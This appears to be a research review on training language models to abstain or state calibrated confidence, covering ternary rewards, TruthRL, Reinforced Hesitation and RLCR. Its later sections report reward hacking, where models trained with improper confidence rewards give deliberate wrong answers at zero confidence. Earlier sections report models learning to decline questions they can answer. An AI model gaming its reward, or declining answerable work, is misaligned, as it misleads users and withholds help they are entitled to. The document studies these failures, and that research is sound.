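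Simulated people can also be too helpful. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in Ask2Decide. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies gave no correcting fact, compared with only 7% for an ordinary language model in the same role. The researchers therefore built a simulated operator that copies the human pattern and withholds the fact 48% of the time. They also score the first plan, because a rejection is a clue. GLM-5.3 Flash's loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections, although it had asked almost no questions.

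### Thrift or haste

A low bill can mean that a system chose its tests well or that it stopped too soon. Nori and colleagues found that weaker models in SDBench considered fewer diagnoses and so never ordered the tests that would have settled the diagnosis. In an extreme example from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), the open model Kimi K2 Thinking immediately diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia in a patient who had leukaemia, without ordering the blood count that would have revealed it.

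Models sometimes answer too early for reasons other than a charge for information. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions. On one question set, five leading models still chose one of the remaining options 55% to 81% of the time. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026), diagnostic success fell by about 20% on average when ten models had to gather the evidence themselves instead of receiving it all at the start.

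One way to check whether a model was right to save on evidence or stopped too soon is to show it what it would have learned. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) did this for cases in which models had submitted a wrong diagnosis before they had enough evidence. With enough evidence, they ranked the right diagnosis first in 49% to 78% of those cases, depending on the model. This shows that stopping early caused many of the errors, but not that continuing would have been worth the price. To measure that, a test must also count the cases in which the early diagnosis was right and more evidence would have been wasted. SearchHorizonBench does so by running every question both ways, stopping and continuing.

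More information can also make a model less accurate. When Wu and Rus forced their model to go through every available test, its error rate rose from 28.3% with the patient's history alone to 34.3%. The model used the results badly, so ordering fewer tests was the better policy for it even if they were free.

Average scores can hide the harm from stopping early. Among ten open models on EDBench-CP, Qwen3.8-27B had the best diagnostic score and the lowest median spending, at $105 per patient compared with $326 to $425 for the others. But it missed 42 of the 139 patients with dangerous conditions such as heart attacks, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, at $374, missed 34. The difference of eight patients could be due to chance. If it is real, a hospital might willingly pay the extra $269 per patient, even though Qwen3.8-27B did better on both of the test's main measures.

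## Training models with a reward for abstaining

Prompts often fail to change how readily a model answers, so several research groups have put the error penalty into training instead. Most use a ternary reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer.

The group-based training described earlier compares each response's reward with its group's average. Suppose a group of G responses contains c right answers and w wrong ones. The average reward is (c − Lw)/G and an abstention scores 0, so training makes abstaining more likely when

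c < Lw, or equivalently c/(c + w) < L/(1 + L).

The second form compares the accuracy of the group's attempts with the break-even threshold. Group comparison therefore applies Chow's rule, using the accuracy of a few attempts in place of the probability of being right.

For example, a group of eight responses might contain two abstentions, five right answers and one wrong one. At a penalty of 1, the average reward is 0.5, so training discourages abstaining. At a penalty of 9, the average is −0.5 and training encourages abstaining, because the 83% accuracy among the six answers is below the 90% threshold.

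None of this works unless the model sometimes abstains. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B, a small open model from IBM, on competition mathematics. The model declined 0.03% of the problems before training and none afterwards, although abstaining earned a higher reward than a wrong answer. The groups contained almost no abstentions for the algorithm to reinforce.

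### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a ternary reward with a two-level one in *TruthRL*. Both gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but abstaining earned 0 under the ternary reward and −1 under the two-level reward. They trained open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents, and used another language model to grade the answers. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG test questions with documents.

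| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Imitating correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

The model trained with the ternary reward gave 3.7 fewer right answers and 20.1 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than the model trained with the two-level reward. If the two models differed only in which questions they declined, the two-level model was right on about 16% of the questions that only the ternary model declined, far below the break-even rate of 50%. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the ternary model declined 84.5%, while the two-level model got nearly all of them wrong.

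Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining and concluded that 0 works best. But they scored all three models with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the same penalty that a reward of 0 trains for. When a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a reward of r for abstaining puts the break-even threshold at (1 + r)/2. A reward of 0.5 therefore trains for a threshold of 0.75, which is the break-even point when the penalty is 3. At that penalty, the model trained with 0.5 would score 3.1 points per hundred questions and the model trained with 0 would score −1.6. The best reward depends on how much an error harms the people who will use the model.

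The choice of grader also affects how often a model abstains. When a simple rule replaced the language model as grader during training, the trained model declined about 96% of the test questions and got almost none right. The rule probably marked many right answers as wrong because of their wording, which would make abstaining earn more reward than answering.

### Reinforced Hesitation

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each of several penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Their main experiment used logic puzzles in which Qwen3-1.7B had to work out which of five to seven islanders were "knights", who always tell the truth, and which were "knaves", who always lie.

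With no penalty, the trained model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, errors fell below 2%, according to the paper, but its more detailed figures for the penalty of 1 (77.5% right and 19.5% abstained) imply an error rate of about 3%. The model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones.

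Training at a penalty of 10 was less smooth. Around step 80, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 it abstained on only 10% of them, while still abstaining on more than 95% of the hard ones. The spike may be due to a rule that responses longer than 4,096 tokens or in the wrong format lost half the error penalty, which was 5 points here. The untrained model exceeded the token limit on about 25% of easy puzzles. At that rate, even a model that solved all the others would lose 0.5 points per puzzle on average, so abstaining was the better choice until the model learned to write shorter solutions.

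The model trained at a penalty of 20 ended up declining every puzzle, which earns 0 points. Training failed to find a better policy, since the model trained at a penalty of 10 earned 0.56 points per puzzle when scored at a penalty of 20.

Models that recovered, or never collapsed, still declined some puzzles they could probably have solved. The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained 72% of the time on one puzzle that the model trained without a penalty always solved. It always declined another puzzle that the no-penalty model solved 87.5% of the time, but that was the right decision if its own chance of success was similar, because the threshold for answering was 91%.

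Mohamadi and colleagues gave the penalty-1 model up to 64 tries at each puzzle, stopping at its first answer. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. So about 79% of the newly answered puzzles were right, well above the 50% needed to break even. But the model gave these answers on a later try, when it could still have abstained, and forcing it to answer on the first try might have produced worse ones.

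The trade-off was less favourable on harder problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Here the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B.

| Training penalty | Right | Declined | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

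Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed 5.2 errors per hundred problems but also removed 0.9 right answers. Raising it from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 errors but also removed 19 right answers. That last increase is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

A developer would prefer one model that adjusts to any stated penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by choosing the penalty at random from the five in the table and stating it in the prompt. The model declined more often at higher stated penalties, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better.

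Training can settle on one level of caution for all penalties. If a model ignores the stated penalty, its expected reward is the same as if every error lost 3.6 points. It can therefore improve a great deal by learning one suitable level of caution, and only the remaining gain depends on adjusting that level to the stated penalty.

### How a model can learn to decline everything

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how a penalty can make a model abstain even on questions it should answer. Many training methods reward the model for good responses and also use a "KL anchor", which pulls the model back toward its original behaviour to stop it from changing too much. The paper shows why this anchor may not prevent the model from declining every question, even if the model originally answered almost all of them.

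Suppose the model answers a question with probability a, and an internal score v controls that probability through an S-shaped curve:

a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

A small increase in v raises a by a(1 − a) times that increase. If answering has an expected score of m, the reward pulls v with a force of

a(1 − a) × m.

If v started at v₀ and the anchor has strength β, the anchor pulls v back with a force of

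a(1 − a) × β(v₀ − v).

The forces from the reward and the anchor both contain the factor a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore gets very little force from either one to start again.

The anchor also penalizes a model only slightly for declining every question. If the model originally answered each question with probability 0.88, declining them all loses it about 2.1β points per question. At a typical strength of β = 0.001, that is about 0.002 points, while answering everything may lose whole points.

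This would do no harm if the model had a separate v for each question. Che and colleagues prove that v would then fall on questions where answering loses points and rise on the others, so the model would end up nearly following Chow's rule. But a model uses the same parameters for all questions, so if most training questions are too hard, they lower a part of v that the easy questions share.

The proof of collapse requires that answering every question loses points on average and that abstaining is a separate action. It also assumes that the decision to answer or abstain depends on a shared confidence signal with a limited range, which prevents the model from quickly separating easy questions from hard ones.

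### Why the reward curve looks healthy

A developer watching the average reward could mistake a collapse into declining every question for progress. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4.5, and the model has a 0.25 chance of being right on 80% of the questions and a 0.95 chance on the rest. If it answers everything, it loses 2.36 points per question on average. If it answers only the easy questions, which is the best policy, it gains 0.145. If it declines everything, it scores 0, which is 94% of the possible improvement over answering everything.

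Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the average loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. Training ten times as long removes about 90% of the remaining loss, and the curve rises steadily toward 0. A graph of how often the model answers questions it can solve would show the problem.

A model that has stopped answering can eventually learn to tell easy questions from hard ones, but the training time this takes grows exponentially with how much the model has to change.

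### How group comparison can change the penalty

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as DeepSeek's method does, can cancel the error penalty once answers become rare.

Suppose 15 of 16 responses abstain and one gives a wrong answer that loses 9 points. The average reward is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 2.18, so the wrong answer's advantage is −3.87. If the penalty were 1, the wrong answer's distance from the average and the standard deviation would both be a ninth as large, so their ratio, the advantage, would still be −3.87. When one response in a group of G answers and the rest abstain, the answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty.

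Right and wrong answers therefore count equally, and training encourages answering whenever the chance of being right is above 0.5. At a penalty of 4.5, it should do so only above 0.82. On questions between 0.5 and 0.82, training discourages answering when answers are common and encourages it when they are rare. The model settles at answering roughly once per group, so its abstention rate is set by the group size, which is unrelated to the penalty for an error.

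To save computation, training often discards groups in which every response earned the same reward, but this doesn't prevent the collapse. Che and colleagues prove that discarding them leaves the reward's total effect on the model per sampled response unchanged. Subtracting the group average from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation preserves the penalty, but the model can still learn to always abstain.

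### Silencing questions that the model can still answer

Che and colleagues tested the theory on two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with short factual questions. They chose the training questions so that the model had a 15% to 35% chance of being right on each question in one group, which made up 80% of the mixture, and at least a 90% chance on each of the rest. The model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so the researchers could read the probability of each choice directly. They trained the models with a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

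In all three runs of the 1.5B model, the median probability of answering 500 high-accuracy test questions fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps, and it was still close to 0 at step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer these questions after the drop, it got 94% to 97% of them right, so it had stopped answering without losing the ability to answer correctly.

In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions and changed nothing else. The median probability of answering the high-accuracy questions stayed at 1.000, so the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions had caused the models to stop answering the high-accuracy ones. In the models that had stopped answering, the measured push from reward was 0 and the push from the anchor was almost 0, as predicted.

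The 7B model started out more cautious. Given the option to abstain, it answered about half of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering also collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the median returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so the model still often declined some questions it could answer. In this single run, a developer who stopped after 5,000 steps would have kept a model that almost never answered.

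These experiments show that the mechanism operates in real language models. They don't show how common it is, because Che and colleagues chose the mixture to meet the conditions for collapse. The models also had to decide whether to abstain before doing any reasoning. Neither the proofs nor the experiments cover a model that reasons at length and then writes "I don't know" in its own words.

### Why some models stop answering and others don't

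Other studies let us check the first condition, that answering everything scores lower than abstaining. Jha and colleagues trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on medical exam questions with different rewards for abstaining. The table compares their results with those from Reinforced Hesitation. For the medical questions, the second column gives accuracy before abstention training; for the puzzles and mathematics, it gives accuracy after training without a penalty.

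| Model and task | Accuracy when answering everything | Break-even threshold | Declined after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, medicine | 47% | 0.375 | 7% |
| Granite, medicine | 47% | 0.5 | 78% |
| Granite, medicine | 47% | 0.65 | 100% |
| Qwen, medicine | 67.5% | 0.375 | 6.5% |
| Qwen, medicine | 67.5% | 0.5 | 16% |
| Qwen, medicine | 67.5% | 0.65 | 41% |
| Qwen, logic puzzles | 84% | 0.91 | 33% |
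| Qwen, logic puzzles | 84% | 0.95 | 100% |
| Qwen, mathematics | 88.5% | 0.83 | 13% |
| Qwen, mathematics | 88.5% | 0.91 | 34% |

Both cases of total abstention occurred where accuracy was below the threshold. Granite's abstention rate rose from 7% to 78% as the threshold passed its accuracy, while Qwen's accuracy on the same medical questions stayed just above the highest threshold. But the puzzle and mathematics models trained at a penalty of 10 still answered most questions, even though their accuracy was below the threshold.

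Some of this abstaining may also have been reasonable. A model that is right 47% of the time and can't tell which of its answers are right should decline every question at a threshold of 0.65. Granite had at least some ability to identify its right answers. At a threshold of 0.5, it answered 21% of the questions and got about 71% of those right, so answering the same ones at 0.65 could have scored slightly higher than declining every question. With about 100 test questions, that difference could easily be chance.

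Reinforced Hesitation differed from the experiments of Che and colleagues in several ways that could have helped. Its models reasoned before deciding, so they could use a failed attempt at a proof as a reason to abstain. They also became better at the puzzles during training, which raised the expected reward for answering. And the comparison within groups didn't divide by the standard deviation, so the penalty kept its intended size.

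The anchor can't explain the difference, because Mohamadi and colleagues switched it off for the puzzles and training still produced both a recovery at a penalty of 10 and total abstention at 20. According to the theory, the anchor would have done little to prevent total abstention even if it had been on.

TruthRL avoided most of the danger by using a penalty of 1. Its threshold is already one half, so dividing by the standard deviation can't move it there. Answering everything also roughly breaks even on CRAG with documents, where the model trained to imitate correct answers never abstained and scored 1.4.

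### Adjusting the reward question by question

A fixed reward gives an abstention the same credit whether the question is easy or hopeless. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's other attempts at the question to adjust how strongly training encourages abstaining. The method adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of every abstention, where p is the share of attempts in the group that are right. The adjustment is +0.67 when one of six attempts is right and −0.67 when five are.

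The researchers apply the adjustment after comparing the rewards within each group. Raising the reward for abstaining on a hard question would also raise the group's average, so training would reinforce any correct answer in the group less. When they changed the reward directly, accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with the ordinary ternary reward.

The adjustment is 0 when half the attempts are right, which is the break-even threshold of the ternary reward TIAR starts from. TIAR therefore strengthens the incentive on either side of the threshold without moving it. It also can't get a model that always abstains to start answering again, because a group of only abstentions has no attempts from which to calculate p.

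TIAR's gain over the ordinary ternary reward was small. Pan and colleagues compared the two on the 31 subsets of *AbstentionBench*, using a score that penalizes both missed and needless abstentions. TIAR did better on 17 subsets in a single training run. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would do at least that well about a third of the time.

Another approach is to teach the model to abstain by example before training it with rewards. Jha and colleagues did this with Granite on mathematics by replacing 30% of the correct answers, chosen at random, with "I don't know". After reward training, the model got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. The version trained on rewards alone never abstained, and got 66% right and 34% wrong. The examples did teach the model to abstain, but it scores higher than a model that always abstains only when the penalty for an error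 is below about 1.35 points, and at all those penalties the version trained on rewards alone scores higher still.

Choosing the examples more carefully didn't help. When the researchers used "I don't know" only for problems the model had got wrong, the model abstained about 60% of the time after this first stage. Reward training didn't fix this, and the model ended up with 21% right and 34% wrong.

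Training Qwen with a reward of 0.3 points for abstaining cut its wrong answers on medical questions from 27% to 10%, but also cut its right answers from 65% to 48%. Whether this improved its score depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The score hardly changed at a penalty of 1 point, but nearly doubled, from about 15 to 29 points per hundred questions, at a penalty of 1.86, which matches the reward used in training.

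A reward can also cover what the model writes when it abstains. As Mohamadi and colleagues describe it, Abstain-R1 rewards a model for declining questions that can't be answered from the information given and for correctly stating what is missing. Such an explanation is more useful to the person asking and harder to produce by rote, because a stock refusal wouldn't identify the missing fact.

### Does the caution carry over?

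TruthRL provides the strongest evidence of transfer to new subjects. Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, but the ternary reward also greatly reduced errors on three other sets of factual questions. When given documents, Llama 3.1 8B got an average of 47.7% of questions wrong across all four sets after training with the two-level reward, and 18.8% after training with the ternary reward. Right answers also fell, from 52.2% to 44.4%.

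Transfer was weaker on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. The ternary model had become much more cautious, declining 69% of them, but it got slightly less than half of the rest right, so it scored just below the always-abstain baseline.

School mathematics problems help show whether a model has only learned a habit of declining, since such a model would decline them too. After training, the ternary model declined 2.7% of the problems, got 12.7% wrong and got 84.6% right, compared with 0.7%, 16.3% and 83.0% before training. By contrast, a model trained by imitation to write "I don't know" on CRAG questions beyond its knowledge declined 91% of the mathematics problems. So reward training can teach a model to decline selectively.

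Mohamadi and colleagues also report that the trade-off between errors and coverage carried over from one set of medical exam questions to another. Both sets cover medicine, so this is weaker evidence of transfer than a result that carries over from factual questions to mathematics.

Much less is known about how models behave when the prompt doesn't state the stakes. Reinforced Hesitation's mathematics prompt gave the points for each outcome and told the model to "solve or abstain", and its puzzle prompt told the model to write "I don't know" if it wasn't confident. Jha and colleagues' prompts also told the model to answer only if certain. None of these results shows that a model would stay cautious when a user simply asks a question.

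A model trained with a single penalty for wrong answers would use the same confidence threshold for a trivia question and a question about a drug dose. The model whose prompt stated the penalty could in principle have learned to tell such cases apart, but it mostly learned an average threshold.

### When a missing answer is not an abstention

Abstentions are also hard to count when a response lacks an answer. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. On 320 test questions, the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%, and overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. The paper uses the term "strategic abstention" for this in its subtitle.

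A length limit may explain most of it. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the prompt asked for the answer at the end. The average response grew from 136 tokens early in training to 250 in the second half, and the reward continued to increase with word count beyond what would fit. A response that reaches the limit loses its last line, even if the model was about to give an answer there.

Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate truncation from a learned reluctance to answer, and they suggest testing the trained model with a higher limit. They also offer a proof that withholding the answer is optimal under their reward, but it assumes that adding an answer line doesn't change a response's citations, jargon or length. Under that assumption, a response earns the same reward with or without the line. The model was right on 66% of the questions it answered, but it answered only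 about 35, too few to show whether it had kept its legal reasoning ability.

The logic-puzzle experiments also had a length limit, but Mohamadi and colleagues counted truncated responses separately from abstentions and penalized them. The limit still affected what the models learned. In 59% of a sample of 44 abstentions, the stated reason was time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". The prompt told the models to write "I don't know" if they couldn't reach a clear answer within 4,000 tokens, so a higher limit might have turned some of these abstentions into right answers.

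## Training models to state their confidence

A model that learns to abstain under one error penalty usually learns a single level of caution. If it instead stated a probability with each answer, a hospital and a quiz site could use the same model, with the hospital withholding every answer below 0.9 and the quiz site showing them all. Several research groups have therefore trained models to report their confidence, using rewards that include a proper scoring rule.

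The best-known method is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Mehul Damani and colleagues describe in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model works through a question, gives an answer, considers how that answer might be wrong, and states a confidence between 0 and 1. It scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between its confidence and that score.

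With a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating its confidence honestly, because the last term is zero when q equals p. The expected reward is then p², so an answer that is more likely to be correct always gets a higher one. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0, so it no longer scores better than a real attempt, as it could under the Brier penalty alone.

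### Results on familiar and new tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. In a separate run, they trained it on mathematics. The table compares RLCR with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The researchers calculated the calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

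| Training and test questions | Accuracy, right-or-wrong reward | Calibration error | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | 53.9% | 0.46 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | 72.9% | 0.26 | 72.7% | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other sets | 52.5% | 0.49 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

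RLCR greatly improved calibration on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. On new questions, its confidence was still off by more than 20 percentage points on average, about half the error of the ordinary model.

The ordinary model stated a confidence above 0.9 for almost every answer. This made it look well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions where every method was right about 90% of the time. On HotpotQA, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (a score of 0.50), while RLCR's scored 0.69.

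The confidence that a model trained with RLCR states also depends on the particular answer. It varied more across 16 sampled solutions to the same question than across 16 assessments of one solution. A model that had only learned which questions are hard would not show this difference.

Most of the improvement comes from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the analysis. A separate model trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right had an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA, almost as good as RLCR with the analysis. On mathematics, it matched RLCR's calibration and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But this approach requires a second large model, and RLCR did better on new tasks.

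In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the mathematics training on three models and found a larger loss of accuracy. RLCR scored 0.6 points below the right-or-wrong reward with Qwen3-8B, 2 points below with Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 points below with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward doesn't favor worse answers, so the loss probably comes from the difficulty of learning two things at once.

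Lee and Lee's own method has the model state a second confidence level within its reasoning. The model loses points for any gap between the two numbers when its answer is right, and for any confidence it stated in its reasoning when its answer is wrong. With the Llama model, the method recovered more than half of the lost accuracy and lowered the calibration error on new tasks from 0.28 to 0.19.

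The extra penalties also make honest reports score slightly lower than understated ones. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 0.5 chance of being right scores highest on average by reporting 0.4 for its answer and 0.2 for its reasoning. The method may therefore work partly by rewarding understatement, which helps a model that would otherwise be overconfident.

### How a small change rewards deliberate errors

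RLCR gives equal weight to being right and to the Brier penalty. If the penalty has a weight of k instead, the best honest reward is

p − kp(1 − p) = p[1 − k(1 − p)].

This is negative whenever p is below 1 − 1/k. At k = 2 it is p(2p − 1), so when the model's chance of answering correctly is below 0.5, it does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting a confidence of 0.

Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one has a similar effect. The model then loses −ln q after a right answer and −ln(1 − q) after a wrong one. The logarithmic score is proper, like the Brier score, but its penalties have no upper limit, so the one point for a right answer isn't enough to offset them.

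| Chance of being right | RLCR | Brier penalty doubled | Logarithmic penalty | Deliberate error at zero confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0 |

With the logarithmic penalty, a real attempt beats a deliberate error only above a probability of about 0.65.

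An unsafe reward of this kind contains a hidden abstention threshold. Doubling the Brier penalty sets that threshold at 0.5, as an error penalty of 1 does in an abstention test, even though the developer never gave the model the option to abstain.

Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one, but the prompt also allowed it to reply "−1" with a confidence of 0. When trained with the logarithmic penalty, it gave that reply almost every time and its accuracy fell to 0. When trained with RLCR, it was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty was 59.5% accurate, and the researchers saw no sign of deliberate errors.

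### Confidence reward hacking in practice

Chee Heng Tan and colleagues did find such errors on ordinary datasets, as they report in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). They trained three small open models with different rewards. The table gives the accuracy of one, Qwen2.5-3B, on four groups of questions. BigMath and DeepMath are sets of math problems, and the modified HotpotQA again has some paragraphs missing.

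| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Right answer, logarithmic penalty | 27.5% | 0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Right answer, doubled Brier penalty | 31.9% | 0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

Training on either the Brier penalty or the logarithmic penalty alone drove accuracy to almost zero everywhere. Damani and colleagues got the same collapse with a model they had already trained for accuracy. They prevented it by applying the reward only to the part of the response after the answer.

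The doubled penalty reduced correct answers more selectively. On the modified HotpotQA, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones. A developer could easily miss this loss, because overall accuracy may still rise during training as the model improves on the questions it keeps attempting.

On DeepMath, the model trained with the doubled penalty gave up even on easy problems, although the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward reached 53% accuracy on them. That is barely above the crossover at 0.5, and the model's chances were probably lower early in training, when giving up would have earned a higher expected reward. As with trained abstention, a model that stops attempting problems produces few attempts that could show it can now solve them.

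The incentive alone doesn't predict when hacking will happen. The success rate on hard BigMath problems was only about 32%, so deliberate errors would have earned more reward on average, but accuracy barely changed under the doubled penalty. Tan and colleagues leave the reasons to future work.

When the model gave up, it sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which a reader would take as an honest abstention. An invented name with a confidence of 0 would have received the same reward, and a product that displays answers without their confidence would present that name as the model's best attempt.

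### What makes a combined reward safe

Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with a stated confidence of c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues call a reward scheme non-hackable if it has three properties. Higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one, no report beats the honest one, and the expected reward for honesty never falls as the chance of being right rises. They prove that, for smooth f and g, a scheme has all three properties exactly when

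f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for every c between 0 and 1,

and f(c) ≥ g(c) as c approaches 0.

When the equation holds, a model gets the highest expected reward by stating its actual probability of being right. If that probability is p and the model states confidence c, its expected reward is pf(c) + (1 − p)g(c), and the slope of this with respect to c has to be 0 when c equals p. For RLCR, both fractions in the equation equal −2.

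The condition at 0 prevents deliberate errors. Under honest reporting, the expected reward changes with confidence c at a rate of f(c) − g(c), the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer with the same stated confidence. The expected reward therefore never falls as long as the gap is never negative. The gap is smallest when confidence is near 0. For RLCR the gap is 2c, which is never negative. With the doubled penalty it is 4c − 1, so a right answer with a confidence of 0 loses a point while a wrong one loses nothing.

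The condition also shows how to fix the logarithmic version. Tan and colleagues reduced the penalty's weight from 1 to about 0.19, which makes the reward safe for confidences above about 0.5%. Accuracy stayed close to that of the right-or-wrong reward on every dataset.

They also prove that every non-hackable scheme is, like the Brier score, a weighted mixture of abstention tests, plus one fixed amount for a right answer and another for a wrong answer. The amount for a right answer must be at least as large as the amount for a wrong one.

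### Leaning towards over- or underconfidence

Safe schemes can still differ in how they penalize a model for misjudging its chances. Under RLCR, overstating or understating the true probability by 0.1 reduces the expected reward by 0.01. A scheme that Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the true probability is 0.8, reporting 0.9 instead lowers the expected reward by 0.039, while reporting 0.7 lowers it by only 0.019. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 3.6 points, compared with just under 1 under RLCR.

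Tan and colleagues arrange safe schemes along a spectrum:

- At the overconfident end is the right-or-wrong reward, which attaches no penalty to any stated confidence.
- Next come schemes that penalize understatement more than overstatement.
- RLCR treats both the same.
- Beyond it are schemes that penalize overstatement more, and the Brier-log hybrid is the most extreme.

In training, models mostly followed this order, from overconfident to less overconfident. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which often failed to put its answers in the required format.

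Except for the right-or-wrong reward, all of these schemes give the highest expected reward only for honest reports, so the choice among them matters only because training is imperfect. A developer who expects some miscalibration might prefer a more cautious scheme for drug doses, but caution may reduce accuracy. With the hybrid, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was 33%, compared with 53% for the right-or-wrong reward. Accuracy on hard problems fell by a smaller proportion, which doesn't fit selective hacking. The very large penalties may instead have made training less stable.

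### Several answers, each with its own confidence

A single confidence score doesn't show what else the model might have answered. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR by having the model list several answers with a confidence for each. For example, for a feverish, underweight patient coughing up blood, one model listed tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty. With three answers, the Brier penalty on each counts only a third as much as getting it right, so the model has even less incentive to make deliberate errors than under RLCR.

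The researchers tested this on simulated patients for whom several diagnoses could be reasonable. The model found 0.77 acceptable diagnoses per list of three, compared with 0.65 for three separate responses from an RLCR model, and used well under half as many tokens. But its first diagnosis was right less often (43% compared with 55%). The reward ignores the order of the list, so it doesn't train the model to put the most likely diagnosis first.

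### Confidence reports compared with trained abstention

If a model's confidence is accurate, applying a threshold to it gives the same decisions as perfectly trained abstention. In practice, training makes neither confidence nor abstention perfect, and studies disagree about which approach works better.

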